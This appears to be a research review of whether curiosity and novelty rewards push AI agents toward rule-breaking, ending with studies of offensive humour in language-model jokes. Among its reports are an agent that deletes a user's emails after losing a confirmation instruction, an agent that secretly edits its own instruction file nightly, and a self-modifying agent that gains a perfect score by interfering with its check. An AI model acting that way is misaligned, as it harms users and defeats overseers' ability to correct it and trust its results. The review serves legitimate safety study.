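In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with no game reward and no signal that a game had ended. To such an agent, they write, death is just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". In practice, the agents avoided it. Dying can be surprising in itself, but it usually took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as play goes on. Running out of lives restores the original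 wall, so a curious agent tries to keep the ball in play.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" removed the end-of-game signal because it reveals part of the task. An agent paid one point for every step it stays alive can get a high score in Breakout without any curiosity. A curiosity bonus that stops at death also rewards survival, because the bonus is never negative and so no outcome can be worse than dying.

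The effect on risk-taking is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and expect 10 units of future bonus, or attempt a jump that either reaches a secret room worth 30 units or kills it. If the jump succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent expects $D$ units of bonus after dying, the jump is worth $30p + (1-p)D$. It beats staying whenever

$$p > \frac{10 - D}{30 - D}.$$

| What follows death | $D$ | Chance of success needed |
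|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the bonus stops | 0 | 33% |
| A restart in very familiar territory | 5 | 20% |
| A restart with plenty still to explore | 8 | 9% |
| A restart more interesting than staying | 12 | None, since even dying is a gain |

The same curiosity reward produces a cautious agent or a reckless one, depending on one line of the training code and on how familiar the current room has become. Burda and colleagues' agents were mostly in the second or third row, because every game repeats the opening, which makes it familiar.

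In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues found that agents explored more rooms when the curiosity bonus continued past a game over than when it stopped there. They argue that continuing the bonus is closer to how people play, because someone attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room risks only the tedium of replaying the earlier part. They still cut off the game's own rewards at each game over, because otherwise an agent could collect an early prize, die on purpose and repeat.

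The skull-jumping agents had separate totals for game rewards and curiosity rewards, and death ended only the game total. By the time they started jumping, they had little game reward left to lose, so the main consequence of a fatal mistake was having to make the trip back. This may explain the jumping as well as its rarity does.

In the physical world, $D$ is often close to zero whatever value the software uses, because a robot that falls off a quay doesn't restart. The theorem that certain exploring agents eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves is about this setting.

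### Counting accidents

The clearest evidence that a surprise objective can favor harmful behavior comes from researchers who were trying to minimize surprise. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching states that were likely given what they had already seen in the episode. They compared these agents with two kinds of novelty-seeking agent, one using random network distillation and the other using the intrinsic curiosity module, a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. The tests included Tetris, two scenes from the shooting game Doom in which enemies throw fireballs, and a simulated humanoid that had to keep its balance.

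In Tetris, the surprise minimizers learned to play almost perfectly and stopped dying. The novelty seekers built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their scores got worse as training continued. In Doom, they took more damage from fireballs over time. Humanoids trained to seek novelty jumped off a cliff and a pedestal, and rolled around on a treadmill, "maximizing the variety (and quantity) of falls".

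The worsening scores are a drift towards harm to the agent. Comparing surprise seekers with surprise minimizers exaggerates the effect of seeking surprise, because part of the gap comes from the minimizers' skill at staying safe. But Berseth and colleagues also added each kind of bonus to the ordinary task reward, which is closer to the comparison the question needs, with and without the bonus. In Tetris and the easier Doom scene, novelty bonuses generally made performance significantly worse.

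Berseth and colleagues' distinction between stable and unstable environments helps resolve the apparent contradiction between these results and the Atari findings, where curious agents avoided death. Little happens in a stable environment unless the agent acts skilfully, so an agent seeking novelty has to learn to play. In an unstable one, blocks pile up and fireballs arrive even if the agent does nothing, so it can get plenty of novelty by letting things go wrong.

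In the Atari game Gravitar, agents trained with random network distillation visited states with 30.8 units more entropy than those visited by a random agent. In Tetris, the increase was only 1.5, well within the margin of error, while minimizing surprise lowered entropy by 11.9. How much failures vary probably matters as well. Losing at Breakout always restores the same wall, but a humanoid can fall off a pedestal in many ways.

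Even in these environments, curiosity sometimes helped. Surprise-minimizing humanoids stayed on the treadmill longer with a novelty bonus, because it helped them discover a better way of walking. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an exploration bonus helped agents find the room the enemies couldn't enter.

Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2023) found the same benefit in a task where harm was penalized. In *Improving robot navigation in crowded environments using intrinsic rewards*, they trained a simulated robot to cross a room of ten moving people who did not try to avoid it. The robot gained 0.25 for reaching its goal, lost 0.25 for a collision and lost a smaller amount for coming too close to anyone. They trained it with and without a small curiosity bonus, then tested each version in 1,000 random scenes on each of two maps.

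| Failures to reach the goal | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People crossing a circle | 6.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| People crossing a square | 5.2% | 3.0% | 4.2% |

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe the higher success rates as fewer collisions, although a robot could also fail by never reaching its destination. The novelty bonus's advantage on the square map (42 failures against 52) could be chance, but the other gaps are less likely to be. The researchers explain that the bonus sent the robot close to people until it could predict what would happen there, and it could then tell a safe manoeuvre from a dangerous one.

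The comparison covers only the trained robot and leaves out collisions during the 10,000 training episodes. A robot that learns about crowds by approaching people may well have hit more of them at first. Those collisions matter less in a simulator than in an airport. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may pull the final policy away from the best one, and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

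An agent can also keep its accident count low by doing nothing, so an inactive agent is a poor baseline. In *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020), an agent that lost points for collisions learned to spin in place until the researchers added an exploration bonus. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with a robot hand, which avoided touching anything when it was penalized for sudden increases in force. A bonus for surprise got it to touch things again, but a bonus for surprising levels of penalty worked better.

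Huang and colleagues reduced that second bonus, the reward for surprise, as the penalty grew. Otherwise, violent impacts would have become worthwhile if they were unpredictable enough. This is a small case of the general problem, in which a reward based only on unpredictability can outweigh a penalty for harm.

Studies built around safety limits help less with this question than their subject suggests. *ActSafe* (2024) found that an agent exploring without limits broke the safety constraints while learning, but it compared that agent with constrained explorers, not with an agent that had no incentive to explore.

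### Curiosity as a way to find bugs

Game developers sometimes want agents that do what players shouldn't be able to do. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at the games company Electronic Arts that released 320 agents into a map 500 metres square and rewarded them only for novelty. The first visit to a spot more than five metres from any earlier one earned a reward of about 0.5, and the reward for returning to that spot fell steadily to zero by the five-hundredth visit.

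The researchers had planted bugs in the map, such as a section of wall that players could walk through, and agents used it to leave the playing area. The agents also found unplanned faults. They climbed a wall that was meant to require a lift, and got into one of two regions that the designers had intended to be unreachable. Some got stuck between two objects until the physics software threw them into the sky. These behaviors break a task's rules, or at least the designers' intentions, but harm nobody.

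The agents rewarded for curiosity covered about 90% of the map in a day, while agents acting at random reached only the easy parts. The curiosity reward clearly helped them learn skills that some exploits require, but it also helped them reach permitted places. Gordillo and colleagues compared how much of the map the agents covered, not how many bugs they found per place visited.

With a reward like this, agents should spread out until they visit every reachable place about equally often, much as every output was equally likely at $L = 1$ in the earlier calculation. The forbidden share of their visits would then approach the forbidden share of the map. If 250 of 25,000 reachable spots were out of bounds, that share would be 1%, far higher than for most players. Because each spot's reward runs out, no single exploit would stay rewarding.

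Testers have since tried to steer this behaviour. *CCPT* (2022) combines curiosity with imitation of demonstrated routes, so developers can set how far an agent strays from those routes. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025) extends the approach to several agents. The testers' choice of curiosity shows that they expect it to find violations. Exploring much of the game would justify that expectation even if violations were no more common in unfamiliar places than in familiar ones.

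### Curiosity in language-model agents

Language-model agents can explore in more consequential ways than leaving a game map, such as opening files nobody asked them to open. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include curiosity among five motives that might lead a model to escape human control. They define it as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope, and measured it in 13 models with two tests.

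The first test gives a model 200 ambiguous requests and records how often it asks a clarifying question. This is an odd way to measure a dangerous motive, because an agent that asks before acting is usually easier to supervise than one that guesses. The second test, which is closer to the definition, has 150 multiple-choice questions in which the model can explore something unknown by giving up some safety. The score is the share of questions on which it chooses to explore.

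Curiosity generally scored lower than the other motives, such as favouring AI over human interests or telling users what they want to hear. In the one model the researchers retrained to reduce its risks, curiosity fell below their threshold for treatment.

These scores measure what a model tends to do when offered the choice, and they don't show whether a surprise objective shaped it during training. A model might explore because it imitates inquisitive people in its training text, even if it was never rewarded for surprise. An agent trained with a surprise bonus that later faded might show no particular curiosity when tested. A low score is therefore mildly reassuring about present models, but it doesn't indicate what would happen if developers started rewarding them for novelty.

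It is hard to isolate curiosity as a cause in the framework's simulated incidents. In one, an agent has to summarize pages from an approved list and comes across a link to private user data. The researchers count a failure only if the agent carries out the risky behaviour and a monitor doesn't notice, so the result depends on skill and concealment as well as any curiosity. A direct test would be to train two copies of one agent on the same task, one with a novelty bonus, and count how often each followed the link. The test would also need to count how often each followed unfamiliar links that were allowed, because a curious agent should open more of both kinds.

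## Novelty search and self-modifying systems

A curiosity bonus usually competes with a reward for doing a task. Novelty search has no task reward at all. It breeds from the candidates whose behaviour differs most from earlier behaviour, so nothing in its reward counts against a violation that happens to be new. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, tell how the idea came to Kenneth Stanley on Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing which ones have offspring. He was breeding an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had sunk and now looked like the wheels of a car. He had found a car without looking for one. He and Joel Lehman later turned this into an algorithm:

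1. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, which is a short list of numbers such as the position where a robot stops.
2. The software runs every candidate in the population and records its description.
3. Each candidate $x$ gets a novelty score, which is the average distance from its description to those of its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_i$, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates:

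$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

4. Candidates that score above a threshold enter the archive.
5. The highest scorers reproduce with small random changes, and the cycle repeats.

### Mazes with and without outer walls

Lehman and Stanley first tried this on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. The mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal, so a search that rewarded closeness could easily get stuck. The description of behaviour was the robot's final position. They ran the same evolutionary software 40 times with each of three scores:

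| Score | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and rewarding closeness needed about 56,000.

Lehman and Stanley counted solutions rather than violations, but their figures still give some indication of how many novel behaviours were useless. On the harder maze, a successful novelty run tested about 35,000 robots before one reached the goal. Nearly all the others were useless as solutions, though rewarding closeness to the goal usually produced no solution at all. No robot broke the rules, because walls enclosed the maze and the robots could not leave.

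Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the maze's outer walls. Novelty search now solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Under novelty search, a robot could score well by stopping at a new spot in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. If leaving the maze counts as breaking the task's rules, the drop in performance suggests that novelty search selected many violations, but Lehman and Stanley don't report how many robots left.

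Comparing areas gives a rough estimate of how many robots could end up outside the maze. Novelty search tends to spread candidates evenly over the descriptions they can reach, which here are stopping positions. If the maze were a square 10 metres wide, and robots could stop anywhere in a surrounding square 30 metres wide, the maze would cover a ninth of the area, so an even spread would put 89% of the robots outside. The share outside would start near zero, because every robot starts inside, and rise as the search spread. That rise would be drift. With the walls in place, the share would stay at zero because no robot could leave.

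In their walking experiment, by contrast, novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked 4.0 metres on average over 50 runs, compared with 2.9 metres when the score was distance walked. Most randomly generated controllers make the robot fall over at once. The description recorded the robot's position over the ground once a second, and after a fall the position stayed fixed for the rest of the trial, so early falls looked much alike. Once the archive held a few of them, a robot had to stay on its feet to do something new.

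Novelty search moved away from falling because this description distinguished few kinds of fall. Berseth and colleagues trained novelty-seeking humanoids that learned to fall in many ways, presumably because their bonus distinguished one fall from another.

### Which violations can count as new

In novelty search, a violation can earn novelty only if it changes the description of the behaviour. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) explain in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* that too much detail in the description can draw the search into irrelevant behaviour, while too little gives different behaviours the same description. In one of their tasks, a swarm of robots had to share a charging station that only one could use at a time.

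Suppose novelty search describes each swarm only by its average battery level. A swarm that takes turns at the charger and a swarm whose members ram each other off it get the same description if their batteries are equally full, so ramming adds no novelty. If a designer worried about damage adds the number of collisions to the description, a swarm with 50 collisions is then far from a swarm with none, and the search will push toward every number in between. The added measure therefore makes the search reward harm. It would be safer to record collisions separately, where they don't affect the novelty score.

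Leaving collisions out doesn't prevent them either. If ramming happens to produce an unusual battery level, the search will favour swarms that ram. Later versions of novelty search breed only from candidates that meet a minimum standard, but the original has no such requirement.

Novelty search can often work even when the description of behavior omits details. When Lehman and Stanley described a robot only by which quarter of the maze it ended in, novelty search still solved the harder maze consistently.

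### Departing from a trend

In surprise search, as Gravina and colleagues define it, each candidate $i$ scores its average distance from the $n$ nearest behaviours $p_{i,j}$ that the software predicts from the last few generations:

$$s(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(i,p_{i,j}).$$

Suppose robots in a corridor stop 2, 4 and 6 metres from the start in three successive generations. The prediction for the fourth generation is 8 metres. A robot that stops there scores zero, while robots that stop at 2 metres and 14 metres both score 6. Novelty search would favour the robot at 14 metres, because the archive already contains robots that stopped at 2 metres.

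Surprise search and novelty search affect violations differently over time. If the population is heading steadily out of a forbidden door, surprise search rewards robots that turn back, and novelty search rewards those that go somewhere new outside. But a violation that is no longer novel can become surprising again once the population has moved away from it. We therefore expect the share of violations under surprise search to rise and fall repeatedly, without a steady drift.

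Gravina and colleagues measured success at solving mazes, so their experiments don't test whether surprise and novelty objectives drift toward norm-violating outputs. Across 60 mazes, their best method combined novelty, surprise and a reward for outperforming similar candidates. It found more solutions in fewer trials than the other methods they tested. They think surprise helped by sending the search back to places it had already visited.

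### Anecdotes from digital evolution

The best-known stories about evolutionary software breaking rules come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues. They asked researchers for surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The collection leaves out unsurprising results, so we can't use it to calculate how much more common rule-breaking is among surprising ones. Only 11 of its 27 headed entries are about cheating, through flawed scores or software bugs. The other 16 are about solutions that were better than expected or that resembled something in biology.

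The surprise in these stories is the researchers' own, and most of the programs had no reward for being surprising. Four cases show why it matters what the search rewarded:

| Case | What the search rewarded | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes for landing aircraft | Gentle, efficient stops | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero |
| Robot arm whose main motor was off | Reaching a target | An arm that whipped its elbow to swing itself round |
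| Robot arm with a disabled gripper | Moving a box to many different places | A way of hitting the box that forced the gripper open |
| Six-legged robot | The fastest gait for each pattern of foot use | A robot that walked upside down on its elbows |

The aircraft brakes would have endangered a real pilot, so the violation counts as harm. But the search rewarded only performance, and the simulator gave a disastrous design a perfect score, so the case is evidence about that score and not about novelty.

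The gripper and the six-legged robot came from MAP-Elites, a method that does reward diversity. As Cully and Demiris (2017) explain in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, MAP-Elites divides the possible descriptions of behaviour into a grid and keeps the best candidate found for each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored candidate at random, changes it slightly and puts the result in the appropriate cell if that cell is empty or holds something worse. A rule-breaking candidate therefore doesn't have to outperform the well-behaved ones in other cells, and the method keeps it if nothing else can reach its cell.

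Of the four cases, the gripper best supports the view that rewarding novelty leads to violations. The experimenters had disabled the gripper to limit what the arm could do, and a search for variety found a way around the limit. This broke the rules of their experiment but harmed nobody. However, the arm with the dead motor got around a similar limit, accidentally created by a simulator bug, when its only reward was for reaching a target. This kind of workaround therefore doesn't require a reward for diversity, and it remains unclear whether such a reward makes it more likely.

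The elbow-walking robot was just as surprising and broke no rule. Its designers described each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty, but the robot filled it by walking on its elbows.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

Some language-model systems now apply a similar search to themselves. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent uses a language model to write software, including changes to its own code. The language model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the parent makes to a copy of itself. The new agent then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

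An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is its test score and $n$ is the number of working offspring it already has. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it doesn't measure whether the agent behaves unusually. A bizarre agent and an ordinary one get the same bonus if they have equally many offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working offspring has a weight of 0.050, and one that solves 20% and has none has a weight of 0.047. The bonus gives neglected agents a turn, so it is at most an indirect surprise objective.

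Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. When the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, the score reached only 23%. With the archive, 41 out of 80 agents could still edit code, compared with 26 without it.

An agent that can no longer edit code is closer to gibberish than to a norm violation, so this result doesn't show that open-ended search makes norm-violating failures less common. The archive can't fully explain the result, because a version that kept it but always used the original agent to make the changes also produced only 26 working agents. Zhang and colleagues report no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they didn't compare the rate of violations with and without the novelty bonus.

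A side experiment scored agents on whether they stopped making up results for tools they had not used, and one agent got a perfect score by interfering with the check. The score rewarded this directly, while the novelty bonus would have been the same for any other agent with as many offspring, so this case, like the aircraft brakes, is evidence about a flawed score.

Later systems don't necessarily put more weight on novelty. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

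### Incidents with self-modifying agents

Sheth and colleagues share Ecoffet and colleagues' concern that open-ended systems are hard to control. They cite two incidents from 2026 as early signs of the problem, both involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act for its user in places such as an email inbox.

In one case, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. During a long task the agent's working memory filled up, and the software that condensed it dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. This harmed the user, but Sheth and colleagues explain that the agent kept pursuing its task after losing the instruction. Their explanation doesn't involve a reward for unusual behaviour, and an agent without such a reward could have done the same.

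In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that guides its behaviour. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This shows that an agent can gradually alter its own rules, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on a safety test from a month earlier. But it isn't evidence about surprise objectives, because nothing in the report suggests that the agent chose instructions because they were unusual. The loss of safety that Wang and colleagues describe in agents trained on their own outputs isn't evidence about surprise objectives either.

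Sheth and colleagues also cite a security audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which had grown to more than 5,400 entries. These figures come closer to a rate than a single incident does, although one skill may have several vulnerabilities. The audit would be evidence about novelty only if it found that unusual skills were vulnerable more often than ordinary ones.

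### Removing only the diversity term

These reports show that evolved programs and self-modifying agents sometimes break rules in ways their designers did not expect. They can't show how often, because researchers seldom write up runs in which nothing odd happened. They also can't show that rewarding novelty caused the rule-breaking, because they don't include runs of the same system without that reward.

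Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment comes close to the right design. The runs with random scores used the same software, robot and maze as the novelty runs, so only the score differed. Researchers could repeat both kinds of run in the maze with missing walls and count the robots that end up outside. Comparing the two counts would show whether novelty search selects for that violation, and counting every few thousand trials would show whether it becomes more common as a run goes on.

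Researchers could compare the original Darwin Gödel Machine with a version that fixes the novelty bonus at 1 for every agent and leaves the archive and the weight on test scores unchanged. This would isolate the effect of the bonus Zhang and colleagues used. But that bonus depends only on how many offspring an agent has, so testing novelty itself would require a third version that rewards agents for behaving differently from those in the archive. In all three versions, researchers should count each kind of violation separately and include only agents that still work. They would also need many runs of each version, because agents in one run share ancestors and a single early violation could spread to dozens of descendants. This would take a long time, since one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

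## Jokes and satire written by language models

A joke takes seconds to write and score, while one run of a self-modifying agent can take weeks. Jokes also depend on surprise, so a system that learns to be funny is under some pressure to be surprising, even if nobody rewards surprise directly. Comedians often use insults and taboo subjects, so if surprise and offence go together anywhere, they probably do in jokes.

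### What makes a joke funny

*Who's Laughing Now?* (2025) summarizes incongruity theory as the view that people laugh at things that conflict with their expectations. The setup of a joke creates an expectation and the punchline breaks it. A good punchline should therefore have fairly high surprisal, but it doesn't have to offend anyone.

Many surprising things aren't funny, however. *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010) gives the example of accidentally killing a loved one. It proposes instead that people are amused when they see something as a violation and as benign at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be, which includes misused words as well as immoral acts. It can seem benign if another norm permits it, if they don't care much about the norm it breaks, or if it feels remote.

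McGraw and Warren asked 66 people to read four short stories, each in two versions. In one story, a man whose father had told him to do whatever he wished with his remains either buried the ashes or snorted them. On average, 44% of readers laughed at the versions with a violation and 5% at the others. But snorting ashes is also much more unusual than burying them, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the violation from the effect of surprise. The four violations differed a good deal:

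| Violation | Readers who called it wrong | Readers who laughed |
|---|---|---|
| A bride's mother pockets the staff's tips | 94% | 32% |
| A man snorts his father's ashes | 82% | 38% |
| A woman sells her virginity to pay family debts | 78% | 45% |
| A company hires a rabbi to advertise pork | 21% | 62% |

Fewer people laughed at the stories that more people condemned. Four stories are too few to establish a trend, but the same researchers found a similar pattern in another experiment, in which 36 students read about a man's sexual contact with a kitten. The story amused 61% of them when the kitten purred and 28% when it whined. Both versions are bizarre, so the difference probably comes from the harm. A reward for being funny might therefore favour mild violations over serious ones.

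*Humor of the Leader* cites six later studies by Warren and McGraw in which benign violation theory distinguished funny things from unfunny ones better than incongruity theories did. Engineers have started using both kinds of theory to write prompts. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes one such joke-writing system, but it summarizes benign violation theory as requiring a benign "violation of expectations", which blurs the distinction between what is usual and what is allowed.

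### Three hundred thousand punchlines

In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) measured humour, offence and surprisal in the same set of jokes. They started with about 540,000 Reddit jokes and used a classifier to select those that relied on stereotypes. They then removed the punchlines, discarded any setup that the classifier flagged on its own, and sampled 10,000 of the remaining setups.

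Six open models each wrote five punchlines for every setup, for a total of 300,000 jokes. The models were three sizes of OLMo-2, plus Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. In one example, an OLMo model finished an innocuous setup with a pun on "bar" that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman.

A general-purpose language model labelled each joke as not funny, amusing or hilarious, and rated its stereotyping and toxicity on similar three-point scales. Dogra and colleagues also scored humour with a network trained to predict Reddit votes, which they used to pick the funniest of the five punchlines each model wrote for a setup. Surprisal is averaged over the punchline's tokens.

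| Kind of joke | Labelled hilarious | Mean vote-based score of the funniest punchlines | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stereotypical | 68.7% | 0.834 | 2.83 in OLMo models, 2.65 in the others |
| Subtly stereotypical | 67.9% | 0.869 | 2.79 in OLMo models, 2.73 in the others |
| Strongly stereotypical | 80.9% | 0.891 | 2.76 in OLMo models, 2.75 in the others |
| Not toxic | 62.1% | 0.844 | 2.63 |
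| Mildly toxic | 90.5% | 0.863 | 3.19 |
| Severely toxic | 83.0% | 0.900 | 2.81 |

The language model gave its top humour label to offensive jokes more often than to other jokes, but the relationship was weak. The correlation with humour was about 0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity. Strongly stereotypical jokes were about as likely as non-stereotypical ones to be labelled "not funny" (11.5% against 11.9%), but less likely to be placed in the middle category.

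If a website kept only the jokes labelled hilarious, the published percentages imply that strongly stereotypical jokes would rise from about 16% of the total to 18.4%, and toxic ones from about 35% to 42%. These are increases by factors of about 1.15 and 1.22, calculated as in the enrichment formula but with funny jokes in place of surprising ones. Filtering for funniness would therefore modestly favour offensive jokes, at least with this language model as the judge.

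### Funnier is not always more surprising

A filter for surprisal would probably do the same for toxicity at first. Weighting the table's averages by how common each kind of joke was gives a mean surprisal of about 2.96 for toxic jokes and 2.74 for all jokes. Because this surprisal gap is positive, a small surprise bonus should raise the toxic share, according to the earlier calculation.

However, these averages pool jokes with different setups, while a surprise bonus ranks punchlines for the same setup. Dogra and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about each token before seeing it. That uncertainty was 2.75 for clean jokes, 3.12 for mildly toxic ones and 2.94 for severely toxic ones, so it rose and fell with surprisal. Relative to this uncertainty, severely toxic punchlines were no more surprising than clean ones. As with buggy lines of code, some of the extra surprisal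 may arise because offence occurs where tokens are already hard to predict. An offensive word early in a punchline may also make the rest harder to predict.

Stronger stereotypes came with lower surprisal in the OLMo models and higher surprisal in the other three. Both changes are tiny, and smaller than the reported spread around the averages. A fall would be plausible, because a stereotype is an association that many people already make. A punchline that relies on one can be easy to guess, and the audience may laugh because they recognize it.

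Offensive jokes can therefore score as funnier without being any harder to predict, so selecting for humour and selecting for surprisal would produce different jokes. If an OLMo model wrote one punchline about a drunken Irishman and another about a forgetful plumber, the first would tend to score higher for humour and the second slightly higher for surprisal. The vote-based score was highest for severely toxic jokes, while surprisal was highest for mildly toxic ones. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* explains that benign violation theory links humour to moderate violations. The language model's labels fit that theory better than the Reddit-based scores do.

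This evidence suggests that toxic jokes are somewhat more surprising than clean ones, but it doesn't settle whether stereotypical jokes are too. The study didn't use a surprise objective, so it doesn't show that one would select either kind. Dogra and colleagues could test this with their existing jokes by picking the most surprising of the five punchlines for each setup and checking whether those are toxic more often than the full set. That test would still provide little evidence about strong surprise bonuses, because the models wrote at a temperature of only 0.6.

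In the 2026 version of their paper, Dogra and colleagues argue that stereotypes probably cause the higher vote-based scores, because the models wrote several punchlines for each setup. But those scores include only each model's funniest punchline for each setup, so the averages mostly compare jokes with different setups. Some setups may be both funnier and more likely to prompt stereotypes.

### Problems with the scorers

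All the setups came from jokes whose original punchlines were stereotypical. This gave the models plenty of opportunity to offend, so the overall rate of stereotyping (55% by the classifier's count) is weak evidence about jokes in general. The choice of setups may also have affected surprisal. If some of these Reddit jokes were in a model's training data, the original punchline would be one of its more predictable completions. The published version raises the related concern that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of writing. Testing that would require a comparison with text that isn't meant to be funny.

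The vote-based scorer gives only a rough measure of what one online community likes. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the votes, and its typical error was 0.68, about twelve times the difference between the average scores of strongly stereotypical and non-stereotypical jokes.

Some of that difference may also come from joking about groups of people at all. For one OLMo model, Dogra and colleagues broke the scores down by type of stereotype:

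| Content of the joke | Mean humour score |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.780 |
| Religious stereotype | 0.747 |
| Mentions a group without stereotyping it | 0.746 |
| Stereotype about a profession | 0.678 |
| Mentions none of these groups | 0.669 |
| Racial stereotype | 0.612 |

Religious stereotypes scored no better than harmless mentions of a group, and racial stereotypes scored worst. A scorer that rewarded offence in general wouldn't produce this pattern.

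The toxicity measurements are even less reliable. A specialized classifier labelled about 71% of the jokes toxic, while the language model labelled about 35% toxic. Dogra and colleagues later used a Llama model to check some serious news headlines, and it labelled about 82% of them toxic, possibly because they mentioned crime and death, whether or not they insulted anyone. Detectors can also miss offence. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues point out in *Harm or Humor* that dark humour often depends on implicit cues and cultural knowledge. Missing subtle offence could widen or narrow the surprisal gap, depending on whether it is more common among predictable or surprising jokes.

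### Human judges and a request not to offend

Human ratings avoid some of these problems. Dogra and colleagues analysed an existing collection of serious headlines that ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had rewritten as satire, with human judgments of whether the results were funny. The rewriting raised the share of stereotypical headlines from about 9% to 18% for ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral, and from 8.5% to 13.8% for GPT-4. Toxicity rose for ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but fell for Mistral.

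| Share labelled stereotypical | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire that people found funny | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| Satire that people didn't find funny | 15.8% | 9.1% | 15.4% |

For all three models, funny headlines were stereotypical more often than unfunny ones, but judging by the percentages, the samples contained only 82, 94 and 99 headlines. Across the three samples, 25 of 117 funny headlines were stereotypical, compared with 21 of 158 unfunny ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The detector rated 85% of the funny headlines and 84% of the unfunny ones toxic, but it also rates most serious headlines toxic, so a real difference would be hard to see.

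Dogra and colleagues also asked two of their models to complete the original jokes "without being offensive":

| Model and measure | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to avoid offence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B, stereotypical | 60.9% | 51.6% |
| OLMo-2 13B, toxic | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| Ministral 8B, stereotypical | 60.9% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B, toxic | 27.1% | 26.1% |

The instruction reduced stereotypes much more than toxicity. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humour is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes, and that many setups have no likely punchline that is both funny and non-toxic. They may be right, but if the detector reacts to subject matter, a joke whose setup mentions a corpse could count as toxic however it ends, and no instruction about the punchline would help. It would be useful to know whether the less offensive punchlines were also less funny or less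 surprising.

By contrast, asking the models to imitate famous comedians raised the average toxic share by about five percentage points on both measures. This is weak evidence about surprise, because several of the 50 comedians are known for offensive material, and a good imitation of them would include some.

### What kind of offence

Other recent studies suggest that a preference for funny outputs increases some kinds of offensive material and reduces others. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, had five leading models play Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest, and often the rudest, card. In each of 4,947 rounds, the models and human players chose from the same ten cards, so differences between their choices reflect their preferences rather than the cards available.

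Four of the five models chose cards about bodies more often than people did (31% to 40% of their picks, against 21%), and also cards about sex (29% to 38%, against 24%). The fifth, GPT-5.2, chose cards about sex less often than people did. All five chose fewer cards about identity, such as race or disability (3% to 5%, against 10%), and fewer about politics and society. Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the reason, even though the prompt told the models they could be politically incorrect.

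These results partly disagree with Dogra and colleagues' finding that stereotypes make jokes score higher. Most of the models in the card game were more heavily developed commercial products, and they chose cards rather than writing punchlines. A card can also mention a group without insulting it. Still, a developer who used one of these models to pick the funniest output would probably get more crude jokes and fewer jokes about race.

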